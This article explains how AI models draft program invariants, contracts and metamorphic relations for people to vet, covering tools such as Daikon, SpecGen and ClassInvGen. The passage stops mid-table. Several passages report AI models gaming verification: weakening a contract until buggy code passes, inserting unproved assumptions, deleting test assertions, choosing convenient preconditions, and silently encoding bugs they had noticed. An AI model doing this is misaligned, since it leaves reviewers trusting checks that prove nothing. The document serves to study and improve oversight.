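# Having AI systems propose invariants and specifications that humans then vet

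## What does it mean for an AI to propose a constraint and a person to vet it?

People usually check an AI system's work one piece at a time, as when an engineer reads a program it wrote. They can also write down a condition that every acceptable result must meet, called a *constraint*, and have a computer test each result against it. For a program that sorts lists of numbers, one constraint is that the numbers come out in ascending order, and a computer can test that on a million lists without anyone reading them.

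Writing constraints is slow, so researchers and engineers now have language models (the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) draft them. An unapproved draft is a *candidate*, and the tool or model that produced it is the *proposer*. A person *vets* a candidate by approving, rejecting or amending it.

### Conditions in place of correct answers

One motivation is that AI produces more work than people can check. Lahiri (2026), of Microsoft Research, writes in *Intent Formalization* that AI generates code faster than people can review it, and that many developers now accept the code with little or no review. The other motivation is that some work is too hard for people to check directly. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) starts with the example of chess engines. They play better than any human, so no human can supply the right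 evaluation of a given position. But even an amateur knows that a position and its mirror image, with the colours swapped, are worth the same. A person who can't produce the right answer may still know a good deal about the properties it must have.

Constraints can even stand in for correct answers during training. Stewart and Ermon (2016), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, trained a neural network to report the height of a thrown pillow in each frame of a video. Ordinary training needs a *label* for each frame, meaning a correct height $y_i$ that somebody has measured, and it looks for the function $f$ that minimises the total error

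$$\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Stewart and Ermon supplied no labels. They minimised

$$\sum_i g(x_i, f(x_i)) + R(f)$$

instead, where $g$ measures how badly the network's outputs break a constraint and $R$ holds any extra terms that steer the training. The $y_i$ have gone. The constraint came from school physics: the height of a falling object traces a parabola whose curvature gravity fixes. For every run of five frames they fitted the nearest such parabola to the network's guesses and trained the network to shrink the gap. Its outputs ended up 90.1% correlated with heights that the researchers had measured by hand for the evaluation. A network that did train on labels reached 94.5%. Designing $g$ can take a lot of time, but the work does not grow with the number of videos, which is most of the economic case for constraints.

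Their next experiment shows what can go wrong. The network had to track a man walking across the frame, under the constraint that he moves at constant velocity. A network that outputs the same position for every frame, whatever the video contains, satisfies this constraint perfectly, since zero is a constant velocity. Without a safeguard, the network always converged to that solution. Stewart and Ermon had to add a reward for varied outputs, and then a penalty for leaving a fixed range, because the reward alone had no upper limit.

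### Kinds of constraint

Most of the standard vocabulary comes from software, and binary search is a convenient example. Binary search looks for a value *x* in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range where *x* could be. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) uses it to introduce Dafny, a programming language with a built-in *verifier*. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that code meets its stated conditions.

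- A *precondition* must be true before a function runs. For binary search: the array is sorted.
- A *postcondition* is what the function must make true when it returns. For binary search: either *x* is at the returned position, or the function returns −1 and *x* is nowhere in the array.
- An *invariant* holds at a given point of a program on every run. At the top of the search loop, *x* is never in the part of the array that the search has already ruled out.
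- A *metamorphic relation* links the outputs for two or more related inputs, and is useful when nobody can check any single output. An example from Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr: a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least 50% to survive the group stage. If it does not, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the relation gives no hint as to which.
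- A *formal specification* is a statement, in a language with exact meaning, of what a program or proof must establish. The essay *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) gives one for a compression library: decompressing compressed data returns the original data.

A function's precondition and postcondition together are its *contract*. The kinds overlap, and a contract in Dafny is also a formal specification.

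### Sound and complete

A constraint is *sound* if it rejects no correct result, and a set of constraints is *complete* if together they reject every incorrect one.

"The output is in ascending order" is a sound constraint on a sorting function because every correct sort satisfies it, but it is far from complete. A function that always returns the empty list also satisfies it, since an empty list has nothing out of order, and so does a function that always returns [1, 2, 3]. The obvious fix is to add that the output has the same elements as the input.

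That phrase needs careful wording. The Quicksort *Case Study* in the tutorial for F*, another language with a verifier, first requires that an item belong to the output exactly when it belongs to the input, then notes that this is a bit weak. A function that turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] satisfies this condition even though it drops a 3. The course notes *Week 9* require the same elements, each appearing as often as in the input. With that wording, the pair of conditions is complete, because for any list of numbers exactly one output satisfies both.

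It is just as easy to write a constraint that is too strict. "Each number is larger than the one before" looks like a fair description of a sorted list, but it is unsound because it rejects [1, 3, 3]. People tend to notice this sort of mistake because correct programs start failing. They are less likely to notice when a set of constraints is sound but incomplete, or *underspecified*, because wrong results pass without causing a failure.

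The definitions above match Lahiri's, but the field has not settled on them. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) and *VerusEval* (2026) swap the two terms. They call a specification "sound" if it accepts nothing wrong, whereas Lahiri calls it sound if it rejects nothing correct. Both usages make sense, since a sound specification is one whose rejections can be trusted in Lahiri's usage and one whose acceptances can be trusted in the other. Anyone reading the original papers has to check which convention each one uses.

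### Propose, screen, vet, enforce

The process has four steps. A proposer drafts candidate constraints. A machine discards those that are malformed or that conflict with results already known to be right. A person vets the rest. A machine then enforces the approved constraints on every new result, either by running them as tests or by requiring a proof.

The proposals need not come from a language model. *SPEEDY* (Cok and Johnson, 2014), an add-on for a common programming environment, gathered suggestions from several tools, including Daikon, which infers likely invariants from a program's observed runs. The add-on recorded whether each suggestion had been accepted, rejected or not yet reviewed.

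A much more ambitious version appeared in November 2026. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude published descriptions of algorithms, mostly from graph theory. For each one, Claude wrote the algorithm as pseudocode, listed the ambiguities it found and how it proposed to resolve them, and drafted a contract. A person reviewed all of this. After approval, the software locked the contract, and Claude could not change it without the person's explicit consent. Random tests exercised the contract only after it was locked, so here some of the screening came after the vetting. The lock also covers every definition the contract depends on. If a contract requires the output to be `Sorted`, for example, loosening the definition of `Sorted` in a library file would weaken the contract without changing its text.

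Wesselink and colleagues verified 37 algorithms this way, with more than 74,000 lines of Dafny and 2,351 lemmas, the small intermediate theorems used to build a proof. The lemmas did not go through the same approval as the contracts.

### Helpers and statements of intent

The lemmas could skip approval because they only help a proof along, and a machine can judge helpers by itself. Loop invariants inside a proof are the standard case. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) sets out the three conditions that a verifier tests. Write *Pre* for the precondition, *Post* for what must be true after the loop, *Inv* for the proposed invariant and *Cond* for the condition under which the loop keeps going:

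1. $Pre \Rightarrow Inv$: the invariant is true when the loop starts.
2. $\{Inv \land Cond\}\ Body\ \{Inv\}$: if it is true before a pass through the loop, it is true after that pass.
3. $Inv \land \neg Cond \Rightarrow Post$: when the loop stops, the invariant is strong enough to give the desired result.

In binary search, the invariant is that *x* is not in the ruled-out part of the array. The search starts with nothing ruled out, so condition 1 holds. Each pass compares *x* with the middle element and, because the array is sorted, can safely rule out one side, so condition 2 holds. If the loop runs to its end, every position has been ruled out, so *x* is not in the array and returning −1 is correct.

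If a model proposes a false invariant, condition 1 or 2 fails, and if it proposes one that is true but useless (say, that the lower bound of the search never exceeds the upper one), condition 3 fails. If all three conditions hold, the loop satisfies the postcondition if it stops, which the verifier checks separately. Nobody has to find the invariant natural or even understand it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it likewise doesn't matter if a model hallucinates nonsense when writing a whole proof, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

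Helpers often make up most of the text. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) shows a C function that adds an item to the end of a linked list. It has 16 lines of program code and needs 34 lines of auxiliary specification before the verifier accepts it. Its two-line contract in effect requires the function to return a list without cycles when given one. A function that returned the list unchanged would also meet that contract, and working on the 34 auxiliary lines would not reveal this.

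The contract is the other kind of constraint, which states what somebody wants. Lahiri's example is a request to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. One reading keeps a single copy of each number and gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and gives [1, 3, 4]. Each reading has an exact postcondition, and a verifier will certify a program that satisfies either one, so only the person who made the request can say which postcondition is right.

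Faria and colleagues observed Claude Opus 4.5 writing three different postconditions for a function that searches an array from left to right and returns a position where *x* occurs, or −1. One was too weak because it also allowed results below −1, one was correct, and one was too strong because it required the *first* occurrence when the description asked for any. The verifier accepted the function's code under all three, because the code does return the first occurrence and never returns anything below −1. Telling the postconditions apart took a set of test cases with expected results, which gave more information about what the function was for. Cok and Johnson had already concluded more generally in 2014 that a tool working from source code can infer only what the software does, and that a verifier can establish only that code and specification agree.

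The two classes are not perfectly separate. Helpers are harmless only if the proposer can change nothing else. Faria and colleagues had to forbid their models to insert unproved assumptions, switch off the check that loops terminate, or delete test assertions, any of which lets a proof succeed without making the program correct. Helpers can also end up in the statement of intent. The compression theorem in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* has a precondition that the data be smaller than 1,024³ bytes, about a gigabyte. Nobody wanted that limit, but Claude chose it because it was enough to finish the proof, and the guarantee covers only data below that size. A person vetting the theorem would have to notice the precondition and decide whether it matters.

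### The cost of writing constraints by hand

The best-known figures on effort are for proofs. Kleppmann cites seL4, a verified operating system kernel whose 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. Language models have already reduced this effort. Wesselink and colleagues used them to finish many of their verifications within hours to a few days.

People disagree about how hard specifications are to write. Hall's classic article "Seven Myths of Formal Methods" argued that the mathematics is easy and that any practising engineer should know it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports, from a practitioner's experience, that specification is harder than Hall claimed. Kleppmann takes a position between the two, saying that a specification is vastly easier to write than a proof but still takes expertise and careful thought.

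People chose to leave their specifications incomplete well before models were used to write them, and difficulty may not have been the main reason. According to *Towards making formal methods normal* (2020), accurate and thorough specifications are extremely rare because teams get little benefit from the effort of writing them and keeping them current. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) describes users who formalise only the properties they judge worth the effort.

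Drafts that take little effort to produce change this calculation, as long as vetting them takes little effort too. Cok and Johnson assumed that validating or correcting a draft is less work than writing one from scratch, which is plausible. But someone supervising an AI system needs to know whether vetting the constraints is easier than checking the answers directly. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* states that formal verification is premised on a specification being much simpler to understand than the program, and doubts that the method is useful when the specification is longer or harder to read.

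Approved constraints can also be incomplete. A reviewer will rightly approve "the output is in ascending order", because it is true of every correct sort. But a program that always returns an empty list also satisfies it, and to notice this gap the reviewer has to think of a condition that nobody proposed.

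## How do tools and language models generate candidate constraints?

The best-known tool from before language models is Daikon, which dates from around 2000. It needs only test inputs to run a program on, not a description of what the program is for.

### Daikon: patterns from test runs

Nimmer and Ernst, in *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications*, describe how it works. Daikon first adds code to the program that records every variable in scope at certain points, mainly where a function starts and where it returns. The user then runs the program on a set of test inputs. Daikon takes a fixed list of templates and fills them in with each variable, each pair of variables and each triple. Some of the templates for numbers are:

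- $x = a$, for some constant $a$
- $x$ is always one of a few constants
- $a \le x \le b$
- $x \le y$
- $z = ax + by + c$

Other templates describe lists, such as "the elements are in order". Each filled-in template is a candidate, which Daikon checks against the recorded values one sample at a time and discards permanently at the first contradiction. False candidates tend to fail early, so the amount of checking grows mainly with the number that survive.

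Take a stack, which stores values in a pile, and its method `push`, which puts a new value on top. (A method is a function that belongs to a data structure.) The stack keeps a count `n` of the values it holds and a capacity `maxSize`, and nobody may push onto a full stack. Suppose the tests call `push` three times:

| Run | Value pushed | `n` before | `n` after | `maxSize` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
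| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

The candidate "the pushed value is 4" fails on run 2. "The pushed value is greater than `n` before the push" holds on the first two runs but fails on the third, where the pushed value is 2 and `n` is 5. One survivor is "`n` after equals `n` before plus 1", which is true of every push. Another is "`maxSize` equals 10", which holds only because the tests made no stacks of any other capacity, but the table alone doesn't show this difference between the two.

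To guard against coincidence, Daikon calculates how likely a pattern would be to appear in random data and reports it only if that probability is below a user-set threshold. Three runs would probably be too few for either surviving pattern to pass this test. But more data of the same kind doesn't help, because a thousand runs on stacks of capacity 10 would make "`maxSize` equals 10" look almost certain.

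In *ClassInvGen*, Sun, Agashe and colleagues (2025) ran Daikon on nine standard C++ data structures. Seven of the 47 invariants it reported were wrong because they reflected how the tests happened to use the structures. For example, Daikon reported `maxSize == 10` for both the stack and the queue, and it reported that a growable array's elements are always in ascending order because the tests had always added them in that order. All seven also passed a separate set of tests, which built the data structures in much the same way. Most of the 40 correct invariants were of little use, since 27 of them amounted to a pointer being valid and never changing. The person vetting the list has to pick out the accidental invariants, and people make mistakes when they do this.

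Daikon can do considerably better than this. Nimmer and Ernst ran it on 11 Java programs, in some cases after extending the tests, and a verifier confirmed 530 of the 554 invariants it reported. They had to add only 55 more by hand to prove that the programs would never crash with certain common errors. Even so, Daikon can only describe what a program does. If a bug made `push` add 2 to the count, Daikon would report that `n` goes up by 2.

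### Houdini: templates with a verifier

Houdini, from the same period, also fills in templates but uses no test runs. *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java* (Flanagan and Leino, 2000) presents it as a tool for a Java checker that examines one part of a program at a time and therefore needs constraints on all the other parts. Houdini generates many candidates, such as `x > y` or `result >= 0`, and runs the checker to try to prove them. It deletes the ones that fail and repeats until the checker accepts everything that remains. Repetition is needed because the proof of one candidate may rely on another. If "`n` is at most `maxSize`" is deleted, any candidate whose proof used it may fail in the next round.

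If the code lets callers choose the capacity, Houdini would delete the candidate "`maxSize` equals 10", because the verifier considers every capacity and not just the ones in the tests. But Houdini also deletes true candidates that the verifier cannot prove. In *ExplainHoudini*, Lahiri and Vanegue (2010) considered it crucial for users to know why each candidate was deleted, since otherwise they could not improve the set.

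Daikon and Houdini can only propose constraints that fit a template. *SpecGen* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a Java method that searches an array for two numbers adding up to a target and returns their positions. For the method as a whole, Daikon and Houdini produce little more than "the array exists" and "the returned positions are not negative". The SpecGen tool, which uses a language model, produced two much better postconditions: the numbers at the returned positions add up to the target, and if the method returns an empty array, no such pair exists.

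### Drafting from code

A model can draft constraints from code or from a prose description. The choice matters because code shows what a program does, while a description shows what somebody wanted, usually less exactly.

Most systems, including SpecGen, draft constraints from code, and Ma and colleagues state that they aim to describe the program's actual behaviour. This approach suits helper constraints and is reasonable for documenting old software that people already trust. But it is circular as a way to check whether code is correct, because a buggy function will satisfy a constraint that faithfully describes it.

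*Seeking Specifications* (Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson, 2025) tested whether a model copies a program's bugs into its constraints or detects them. It used DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and 50 C programs, including textbook exercises such as binary search. Each program had four versions: the original, one with a subtle bug, one with meaningless placeholders for function names, and one with both changes. The model wrote three specifications for every version, nearly 600 in total.

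The model's reasoning suggests that it identified the program's purpose in all but three cases. In those three, the program had placeholder names and a bug that made it resemble a different, equally sensible program. The model also detected most of the bugs without being asked to look for them, catching 110 of 150 with the original names and 117 with placeholders. It did much worse on famous but intricate algorithms, detecting only 9 of 30 bugs with the original names. With Kahan summation, a way of adding numbers with less rounding error, it spent most of its reasoning on working out what could usefully be specified.

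But identifying a bug did not change the specification. In every piece of reasoning that the researchers examined, the model decided to describe the code as given. One program checks whether a word is a palindrome, but a planted bug makes it compare the first letter with the invisible marker after the last letter. DeepSeek-R1 identified the bug in its reasoning and still specified the wrong behaviour. When the researchers changed the prompt to mention that the code might contain bugs and to ask for the intended behaviour, the model specified a correct palindrome check.

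Granberry and colleagues write in their introduction that reasoning models almost always target the intended behaviour. Their detailed results support this only when the model was prompted to do so, and the researchers do not count how often the revised prompt succeeded. Many of the programs were also standard ones that the model identified partway through its reasoning. The researchers report that it handled unfamiliar code too, but I expect a company's own pricing rules to be harder because there is no well-known version for the model to draw on.

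The default behaviour is the worrying one for vetting, because the model had found the bug but a person who saw only the finished specification would see no sign of it. One remedy is to have the model report its doubts along with its draft, much as Wesselink and colleagues had Claude list the ambiguities it found in each algorithm's description.

The candidates also depend on what else is in the prompt. When Granberry and colleagues added records of test runs, the model sometimes repeated Daikon's mistake. For example, one program adds an extra full stop wherever a line begins with one. The only relevant test had such a line at the start of the text, and the model's specification covered only that position. In another experiment, they added a list of possible crashes from an analysis tool. For a program that classifies triangles, the model wrote preconditions to prevent numerical overflow,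 but otherwise required only that the answer be one of the four permitted codes. Without the list, it had specified which triangles should get which code.

### Drafting from prose

A model that drafts a specification from a prose description alone cannot copy bugs from the code, but it can still misread the description. A verifier has no code to compare the draft with, so people usually check the draft against a few examples of inputs with their correct outputs.

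*Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) uses such examples while the specification is still unfinished. In one problem, some cells of a rectangular grid contain walls. A bomb destroys every wall in its row and column, and the program must decide whether a single bomb can clear the grid and, if so, where to put it. Expecto has a model write the top level of the specification first. This level requires a "yes" answer to give a valid position that wipes out all the walls, and allows a "no" answer only if no such position exists. "Valid" and "wipes out all the walls" are left in prose at first, and the model then formalises them one by one.

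Suppose the model defines a valid position by counting rows and columns from 0, as programmers usually do. The problem includes an example with a one-cell grid containing a wall, for which the correct answer is "yes, at row 1, column 1". Under the draft definition, the only valid row is row 0. Expecto passes the example to a solver, which checks whether any meaning for the part still in prose, the effect of the bomb, would make the example correct. None does, so the definition of "valid" must be wrong, and Expecto returns it to the model with an error message.

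Expecto produced 1.2 to 2.8 times as many correct specifications as methods that have a model write everything at once, depending on the baseline. The examples are optional, but without them Expecto can check only that the draft is well formed, so a misreading such as the wrong sense of "remove duplicates" would pass.

### The guess-and-check loop

Expecto's cycle of drafting, checking and redrafting is typical. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, call this pairing of a model with a formal checker a *guess-and-check* architecture. For constraints drafted from code, it usually runs as follows:

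1. Split the program into functions and loops, and start with those that depend on no others.
2. Show the model one of these pieces, along with the constraints already accepted for any functions it calls.
3. Have the model propose candidates.
4. Have a verifier try to prove each candidate from the code.
5. Keep the candidates that it proves, and return the rest to the model with the verifier's error messages.
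6. Have the model revise the failures, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until nothing fails or the attempts run out.
7. Move on to the next piece.

Houdini runs a version of this loop that uses templates instead of a model and deletes failed candidates without revising them. AutoSpec, described in *Enchanting Program Specification Synthesis by Large Language Models using Static Analysis* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), also deletes failures but then asks a model for more candidates. It stops when the accepted candidates are enough to prove a property the user supplied, or after five rounds. It can then drop every constraint the proof does not need, which leaves a person less to read.

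SpecGen sends error messages back to the language model for up to ten rounds. Its designers noticed that candidates that still failed were often nearly right except for a wrong operator. SpecGen therefore tries variants mechanically, swapping `<` for `<=`, plus for minus, or "for all" for "there exists", and favours those with the fewest changes. With GPT-3.5, conversation alone produced verifiable specifications for 218 of 385 Java programs, and the full system did so for 279.

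The large gain from mechanical search suggests that the model was poor at revising. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) measured how well models do this. The tested models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, found a correct loop invariant for at most 78% of problems. They could repair at most 16% of incorrect invariants, even with the verifier's feedback. These models are now old, but in 2026 Pirzada and colleagues tested models that run on a company's own machines and still found that adding the verifier's counterexamples to the prompt did not help and often made the results worse.

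Their system, VeriBMC, therefore does part of the repair itself. One of their examples is this loop, where `y` can start with any value:

```
x = 1; y = anything;
while (x <= 10) { y = 10 - x; x = x + 1; }
assert y < 10;
```

VeriBMC begins as Houdini would, with simple comparisons between variables and constants. It proves $x \ge 1$ and $x \ge 0$, which are not enough to show that $y < 10$ at the end. Only then does it turn to a model, which might propose

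$$y = 0 \;\land\; (x = 1 \lor x + y = 11).$$

The verifier rejects this candidate because $y$ need not be 0 at the start. VeriBMC splits it at the "and" and tests the two halves separately. The half about $y = 0$ fails. The other half holds because $x$ is 1 at the start, and each iteration sets $y$ to $10 - x$ and then adds 1 to $x$, so afterwards the two always add up to 11. When the loop stops, $x$ is at least 11, so $y$ is at most 0, and this half alone is enough to prove the assertion.

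The templates and the splitting matter less with better models. Together, they let VeriBMC solve 35 more of 499 problems with the weakest of five models, but only 3 more with the strongest.

The loop can also weaken statements of intent, because in systems that draft from code, the code stays fixed and only the candidate can change. Suppose a function should return an index below `n`, but a bug makes it sometimes return `n` itself. If a model proposes the intended constraint, `result < n`, the verifier correctly rejects it because the code violates it. One of SpecGen's variants is `result <= n`, which passes but permits the bug that the original constraint would have exposed. A model revising its own draft after an error message could easily make the same change. This behavior is appropriate for a helper, but a failed contract may be the most valuable candidate in the batch, and a person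 should see it before the loop repairs it.

### True but weak candidates

Since the loop keeps whatever the verifier accepts, it favors candidates that constrain the program very little. AutoSpec's stopping rule has a similar effect. In Wen and colleagues' main example, a sorting program, the property to prove is that each element is no larger than the next. Their annotated version proves this, but its contract for the sorting function doesn't require the output to keep the input's elements.

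The newest systems differ from earlier ones mainly in checking whether candidates are too weak, as well as whether they are false. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with *mutants*, copies of the program with a deliberate change, such as a plus turned into a minus. Once the verifier has accepted a set of candidates, SpecSyn checks them against each mutant. If a mutant satisfies all of them, its behaviour differs from the original's in a way the candidates don't capture. If fewer than 75% of the mutants violate at least one candidate, SpecSyn shows the model a mutant that satisfied them all, asks how it differs from the original, and requests a constraint that captures the difference.

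*SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses another problem with weak constraints, which is that they can cause failures in other functions. Suppose the loop has accepted "the result is not negative" for a function that returns the size of a stack, but the constraints on a second function that calls it rely on the size never exceeding the capacity. The second function's constraints will fail however often the model revises them, because the constraint accepted for the first function is too weak. Earlier systems, including SpecSyn, never revise accepted constraints. SpecAgent can trace the failure to the earlier constraint, strengthen it and continue from there.

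SpecAgent also has a neat test for weak postconditions, which needs no mutants. It writes a small program that calls the function twice with the same input and asks the verifier to prove that the results are equal:

$$m := f(x), \quad n := f(x), \quad \text{assert } m = n.$$

The verifier can use only the function's contract, not its code. If the contract guarantees only that the result is not negative, $m$ could be 3 and $n$ could be 5, so the proof fails. The failed proof goes to a separate model, the critic, which decides whether the contract needs more work.

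However, pressure towards stronger constraints can go too far. Ma and colleagues count postconditions as correct if they allow every input–output pair that the function actually produces, and as ideal if they also allow no others. That ideal suits a helper but can be wrong for a contract, even when the code has no bugs. In the array search from Faria and colleagues, any position of *x* is acceptable, so the correct postcondition allows two answers when *x* occurs twice and would fail the double-call test. A critic that treated this failure as a weakness would add a requirement to return the first occurrence, making the contract too strong.

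It is unclear how long purpose-built systems will be needed. General coding agents can now run the verifier, read its messages and revise their own drafts without anyone designing the loop. In the SpecSyn experiments, SpecSyn proved 1,022 of 1,421 target properties, while OpenAI's agent Codex, using GPT-5, proved 883. SpecAgent had a similar lead, with 604 of 811 targets against 523 for its best rival.

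### Class invariants

Each constraint so far has applied to a single function or loop, but some apply to a whole *class*. A class, such as the stack, is a bundle of data and the methods that work on it. A *class invariant* must hold as soon as an object of the class exists, and before and after every call to one of its public methods, which are the ones outside code may use. For the stack, one class invariant is that `n` is never below 0 or above `maxSize`.

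Class invariants can be more concise than separate preconditions and postconditions. Sun and colleagues give the example of a method that joins two linked lists in Z3, a solver that Dafny and other verifiers rely on. Both lists must be intact before and after the method runs, so the same condition appears four times, but it needs only one definition as a class invariant.

A class invariant can also catch errors that don't show up in a method's output. A hash table, for example, has a setting for how full it may get before it grows. When Sun and colleagues changed this setting from 0.75 to −0.75, the altered program passed all its ordinary tests but broke the invariant that the setting is positive. Across the nine data structures, model-written invariants caught 118 of the 1,057 altered programs that the ordinary tests had missed.

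Class invariants are hard to write because they depend on every public method at once, and a condition that looks obvious from `push` may fail after some other method. ClassInvGen, Sun and colleagues' system, has GPT-4o draft both the invariants and the tests used to filter them. C++ has no built-in verifier, so the tests take its place in the guess-and-check loop. They need no expected answers because they only have to take the object through many different states while the program checks each candidate. ClassInvGen keeps the set of tests that exercises the most lines of code, gives the model up to three chances to repair each candidate that fails, and discards those that still fail. All the candidates that remained after filtering passed the benchmark's own tests, compared with 77% without the filter. When the researchers read through the results, they found no accidental invariants of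 the kind Daikon produces.

They then tried it on Z3 itself, and one of Z3's main authors reviewed the 56 candidates for its most complicated class. The reviewer judged 11 distinct invariants correct and useful, including 2 that the developers had already written. Another 5 were correct but of limited use, 16 were correct but useless (some repeated what the compiler already checks), and 2 were wrong. The other 22 were repeats. The reviewer therefore had to read about five candidates for each useful one.

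## Can models propose relations between answers when no single answer can be checked?

Most of the constraints so far describe a single run of a program, such as that the output is in order or that the count never exceeds the capacity. These constraints help little when it is hard to know whether an answer is right. If a program returns 0.9416 for the sine of 1.3, the result meets the condition of being between −1 and 1, and only someone with another way to calculate sines can tell that it should be about 0.9636.

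*Metamorphic testing*, which dates from 1998, gets around this by running the program more than once. Every sine satisfies

$$\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x).$$

A tester picks an input such as 1.3, works out the *follow-up* input π − 1.3, which is about 1.8416, and runs the program on both. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, at least one of them is wrong. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general form as

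$$R_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)),$$

where $f$ is the program under test. $R_i$ relates the inputs (here, the second is π minus the first), and $R_o$ is what must then be true of the outputs (here, they are equal). The tester can repeat this for a million values of $x$ without looking up a single sine.

Many wrong programs can still satisfy a single relation, though. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this one, and so does one that returns half the true sine. Adding the relation $\sin^2(x) + \sin^2(\pi/2 - x) = 1$ rules out both, but a program that always returns 0.7071 still passes, up to rounding.

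### Consistency checks for forecasts

Forecasts suit this method because the right answer may not be known for years. One pair of questions from Fluri and colleagues asks whether more than half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, and whether half or fewer will be. Nobody can mark either answer today, but exactly one of the two things will happen, so the probabilities must sum to 1:

$$P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1.$$

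In their 2023 experiments, GPT-4 missed this sum by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of 175 pairs, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo did so on 52.6%.

The method also works on chess engines. An engine's evaluation of a position should barely change after it plays the move it rates best. Fluri and colleagues tested this on 400,000 positions with Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far above human level. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move its estimate fell to 0%. The evaluation shifted by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in only 0.2% of positions, so finding failures in a strong system may take a deliberate search. Another relation is that rotating or mirroring a board without pawns should not change the evaluation. An algorithm that evolved positions to provoke inconsistency found up to nine times as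 many failures of this relation as random sampling did.

People wrote all of these relations. In later work, people still chose the relations, but models wrote the questions to go with them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) took ten relations from probability theory. Given questions about two events, GPT-4o wrote matching questions about whether both would happen and whether at least one would. Another model call discarded sets that did not fit the relation, such as those where the supposed negation wasn't a negation. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write each question's opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of broader and broader events.

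Humans need to vet the claim that two particular questions are opposites, but not the laws of probability. For example, "Will Smith win?" and "Will Jones win?" are not opposites if a third candidate is running.

Newer models still fail some of these checks. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its day, failed the negation check on 58% of Paleka and colleagues' pairs from prediction markets. A pair counted as a failure if the forecasts were at least about as inconsistent as giving two opposite outcomes 50% and 60%. Yuan and colleagues still found inconsistencies in a forecaster built on GPT-5.1. However, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two simple checks, one of which requires "bitcoin above $200,000" to be at least as likely as "bitcoin above $220,000". The results may differ because those outcomes belonged to a single event, whereas Yuan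 and colleagues ran their forecaster separately on every question.

### Drafting relations from documents

Probability theory supplies relations for any forecaster, but someone has to work out the relations for a wind turbine simulator from what the software is supposed to do. Shin, Pastore and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generating Executable Metamorphic Relations Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 for this. Siemens supplied four technical documents, totaling 83 pages, on marine design, wind turbines, aircraft propulsion and aero-acoustics. A single prompt asking for relations produced nothing meaningful, so the researchers split the task into steps. The model read a document, picked out sentences about the software's inputs and outputs, and rewrote those sentences as relations.

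In one example, the requirements for an online shop mention search filters. From those requirements, ChatGPT derived the relation that adding a filter should reduce the number of results or make them match the filter more closely.

The four documents yielded 50 relations. Three Siemens practitioners rated them, with two people covering 14 of the relations and one person covering the other 36. That gave 64 ratings for each of three statements:

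| Statement about the relation | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is easy to understand | 49 | 12 | 3 |
| It captures a property that testing needs to consider | 41 | 10 | 13 |
| It helps identify the expected outputs for given inputs | 18 | 19 | 27 |

The ratings for expected outputs are discouraging because relations are meant to distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. One practitioner explained that most of the relations were correct and useful as reminders of what to test, but too generic to derive a test from. The shop example has the same weakness because it doesn't specify how to measure a closer match. Another practitioner thought the choice of documents might be the cause, since Siemens could not share its actual requirements and had picked non-confidential material instead. The survey also had no question about whether a relation was true, so it gives no count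 of false ones.

A relation written in English has to be translated into code before a machine can enforce it. Shin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 translate ten published relations about web security into a testing language, and judged 107 of the 136 resulting statements correct. Some of the errors would have disabled the test. One statement checked that a page was an error page instead of checking that it was not, and three left out the comparison between outputs. A person who vetted only the English relations would have missed these errors.

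### Experts and a GPT evaluator

Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2025) looked at quality more directly in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise*. GPT-4 wrote eight relations for each of nine systems, ranging from a sine function to automatic parking. One of the relations for the sine function was sin(x) = sin(π − x). People with several years of software testing experience scored the relations on seven criteria, as did a "GPT evaluator", which was GPT-4 with the criteria in its instructions.

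Completeness was worth one point and asked only whether a relation had all its parts: a starting test, a rule for the follow-up input and a rule for the outputs. Correctness, generalizability, novelty, clarity, computational feasibility and applicability to the system's main features were worth up to three points each. Experts and evaluator agreed that every relation was complete, but they differed on much of the rest. These are the average scores for four of the systems:

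| System | Correctness (experts / GPT) | Novelty (experts / GPT) | Total out of 19 (experts / GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 2.4 / 3.0 | 1.0 / 3.0 | 16.3 / 19.0 |
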